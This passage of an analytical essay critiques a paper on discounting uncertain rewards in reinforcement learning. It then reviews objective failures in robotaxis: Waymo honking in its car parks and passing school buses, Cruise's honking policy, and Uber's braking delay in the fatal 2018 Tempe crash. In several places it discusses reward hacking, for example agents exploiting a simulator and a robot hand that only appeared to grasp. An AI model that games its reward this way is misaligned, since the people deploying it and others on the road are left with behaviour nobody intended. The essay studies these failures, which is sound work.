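The main tests used grids with a goal worth 10 and traps that appeared to be worth 4 but were harmful. On the smallest grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 with ordinary learning to about zero with the full method. Discounting only for disagreement among the value estimates left 4 visits, and discounting only for disagreement among the raters left 9. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting left 13.5. For the last 100 attempts on the largest grid, the paper reports a fall from 141 to 10 in one place and from 4,289.5 to 274 in another. Both are cuts of about 93%, but it isn't clear why the totals differ so much.

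On the smallest grid, the agent may have avoided the trap without ever reaching the goal. Its average true return was −4.0. Each step subtracts 0.1 and an attempt lasts at most 40 steps, so an agent that wandered until time ran out, reaching neither the trap nor the goal, would get exactly this return. The paper also reports an average observed return of 9.1, which would fit an agent that did reach the goal, and it doesn't explain how both figures can be right.

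The simulated raters also made the problem easier. Each gave the true reward plus random noise, and one was five times as noisy at traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the traps. Real raters may all make the same mistake, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. They would then agree, σₕ would be small, and the false reward would barely be reduced unless the value estimates happened to disagree.

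Singha also tested two simulated walking robots. On the two-legged walker, other methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounted agent stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky movement. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator, but they could also mean that the robot walked faster. When λ was below 2, the grid agent sometimes went back to the traps, and when λ was above 10, it explored so little that it could fail to reach the goal.

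The formula has a more basic problem for driving, where designers often write rewards as penalties. Dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero, so uncertainty raises a bad action's score. Suppose everyone agrees that silence is worth −5, while honking outside a block of flats at night is worth −7 on average, with enough disagreement to make the divisor 2. Honking then scores −3.5, which is higher than silence, so the car honks. Singha's proof that more uncertainty always lowers an action's score covers only actions with positive values.

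## Cases from cars on public roads

In the summer of 2024, driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, honked at night outside blocks of flats in San Francisco. The evidence about cases like this comes from company statements, news reports and government investigations, and the companies have not published the objectives behind their cars' behaviour. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a programmer wrote a rule such as "honk if a car reverses towards you" or the car learned the habit from a reward. Either can fail when the car meets situations that the person who chose the rule or reward did not have in mind.

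### Honking in Waymo's car park

Waymo introduced a feature in January 2024 that made a car honk when another vehicle reversed too close to it, according to Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, the company said the feature had worked very well in the city, but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own parking lots.

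One of those lots was next to apartment buildings at Second and Harrison streets, where the honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Cars backing into spaces set off the horns of the cars around them. A neighbour quoted in NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco neighbors say repeated Waymo honking is keeping them up* said it was worst at about 4 am and in the evening rush hour. Waymo replied that its cars "may briefly honk" in its lots. Another neighbour, quoted in the Los Angeles Times's *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, disputed the word "briefly" and said the honking happened "multiple times a day, at all hours".

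Waymo announced a fix on Tuesday 13 August. That night, several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside it, got stuck behind one another and honked, according to The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*. Waymo installed a second fix on Wednesday, and the next couple of days were quiet. At the weekend, so many cars came back at once that they queued in the road outside. One car reversed, the car behind it honked and reversed too, and the cars further back did the same.

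On Monday 19 August Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product director, apologised on a neighbour's livestream of the lot. Nihalani said that Waymo had updated all its cars (Engadget, *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*). He said the honking feature was part of an effort to reduce collisions, including those that weren't Waymo's fault (quoted in Pena, 2024, *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*). The cars did not recognise one another as Waymos, so they honked at each other as they would at a human driver (NBC Bay Area, *San Francisco residents speak out as Waymo works to stop honking issues*).

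When a car reverses towards another on a street, its driver often hasn't looked, so a honk may prevent a crash. In the car park, the reversing car was a robotaxi with sensors on all sides. The trigger was the same, but the honk had almost no benefit and woke the people next door. Pan and colleagues would probably call this a fault of scope. A staged test like SemanticPlan would have revealed the fault only if it had included a car park full of robotaxis.

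The early fixes seem to have targeted specific places, first the lot and then the cul-de-sac, and the honking came back a few metres further on. A car that could detect when it was facing another Waymo would not have needed to honk in any of these places. Waymo said it would love to have such a feature, but the fixes it described only prevented honking in and around this lot. The Miami Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving San Francisco Condo Residents Mad* reports that residents of another San Francisco building, where Waymo uses two floors of the garage, also complain of late-night honking, though the cause there may be different.

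### Cruise's silent cars

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors and since closed, made the opposite mistake. In *To Honk or Not to Honk, That is the Question* (2023), the company explains that it first designed its cars to avoid honking because it didn't want to add to the noise in the neighbourhoods they drove through. The cars waited without honking while inattentive drivers drove or backed into them. Of the 36 collisions in Cruise's first million driverless miles, seven involved another driver reversing into a Cruise car.

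Cruise then reviewed its collisions for cases where a honk might have helped. It considered the type, distance and speed of the approaching road user. It chose a quick double chirp and put the feature in its driverless cars in August 2022. The company reports that collisions a honk could have prevented then fell by a factor of five, while its fleet of more than 200 cars honked about six times a day in total.

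That is about one honk per car per month, so the cars were quiet. The safety result is harder to assess, because Cruise itself decided which collisions a honk could have prevented, and it doesn't give the numbers before and after or say whether it adjusted for mileage. If the number before was as small as seven, a few more or fewer collisions would change the factor of five considerably.

In terms of the toy horn problem, Cruise at first gave too much weight to the nuisance of a honk, and Waymo's cars later acted as if honking caused none. Both companies were trying to prevent the same kind of accident. Cruise had also noted that even a friendly beep may sound unfriendly in a quiet neighbourhood at 2 a.m., but neither the time nor the place is among the three factors it names.

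### More assertive cars

Waymo's cars had a reputation for being too polite. By June 2025 they had started to creep forward at a crossing once a pedestrian was nearly clear, as many human drivers do, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), which draws on a San Francisco Chronicle report. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, argued that assertive cars are more predictable because they do what other drivers expect. Waymo also said the change had made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

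*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, gives less flattering examples. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn, and a car startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Chris Ludwick, another Waymo product director, confirmed that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and said that passive cars become disruptive on busy streets. He also pointed out that road rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so Waymos now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

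These anecdotes don't show how often the cars broke the law or whether the company intended each manoeuvre, and Ludwick wouldn't discuss individual incidents. But the delivery truck case clearly involves competing objectives, and someone at Waymo must have decided, directly or through training, how long a car should wait before it crosses the line.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and past children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October with a notice describing the incident, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

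Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way.

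The software already had the aim of not blocking buses, apparently without causing this behaviour. The aim became dangerous when a change elsewhere in the software altered the car's predictions. An objective can therefore pass its tests and fail later, even if no one edits it. Either a better prediction or a better priority between the two aims could have kept the car still. Waymo changed the priority so that staying stopped for a school bus would outweigh moving out of another vehicle's way.

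The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It finished installing the new software on 17 November, before announcing the recall. The recall report attributes the violations to the change in prediction and doesn't mention assertive driving. The two changes happened in the same year, but that isn't evidence that one caused the other.

### After the recall

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* says that the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said that its updates resolved the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, cited the district's list of 19 incidents and asked the company whether it would comply, but Waymo declined to do so.

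At least one later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If the car relied on that answer, changing its priorities would not have helped.

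Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. A reward inferred from the traffic on that street that morning might have included hardly any penalty for passing a stopped school bus.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). However, the faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the new inquiry. If NHTSA's count covers that whole year, most incidents could fall after the update even if the weekly rate had dropped by two thirds. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's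 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

### One second without braking

On 18 March 2018, a test car in Tempe, Arizona, delayed braking and struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives a detailed account.

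The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently, so they had programmed what they called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt change in braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. If full braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake fully. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

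The car was travelling at about 43 mph, so it covered most of the remaining 22 metres or so during the one-second delay. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation suggests that braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the system detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph. She might still have died, but slower impacts are much less likely to be fatal.

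Uber's design treated hard braking as worthwhile only if it would prevent a crash altogether, so it gave no value to making an unavoidable crash less severe. It also relied on the operator, but didn't alert them until the one-second delay was over. Volvo's own emergency braking couldn't brake the car either, because Uber had switched it off while Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and had the car brake even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision. Like a horn penalty, action suppression requires a judgement about how many unnecessary interventions to accept to prevent one crash. However, people wrote the suppression rule, so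 this case doesn't involve a trained agent exploiting a reward.

### What companies say about reinforcement learning

Waymo now trains its cars with rewards. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the driving program by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A second program, the Critic, evaluates the driving in simulation and on real roads. When the Critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on those too.

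Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. It therefore relies on the Critic for much of its definition of good driving. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo lists some of the Critic's criteria: safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. It doesn't say how much weight each has, or whether the Critic also considers disturbance to people sleeping nearby.

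Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving program would be "grading its own homework". But it builds the Critic and the driving program from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. This layer could stop some behaviour that a faulty reward encouraged if it broke one of those limits or laws, but a legal but pointless honk might well pass.

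Other companies' rewards are harder to infer from their designs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Engineers can train such a network by imitation, by reinforcement learning or by both, so knowing that a system is end-to-end isn't enough to tell what it was trained to maximise.

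Waymo evidently takes reward hacking seriously. An advertisement for a 2026 internship, *2026 Summer Intern, PhD, Software Engineer, DUE*, lists looking for "potential instances of reward hacking" in simulator training among the intern's duties. Another, *2026 Summer Intern, MS/PhD, Software Engineer, Planner Selection*, mentions experiments on how to formulate the reward, meant to affect how Waymo's cars drive. Neither shows that a car on the road has exploited its reward. An investigator would need the reward function to establish that, and Waymo has not published it.
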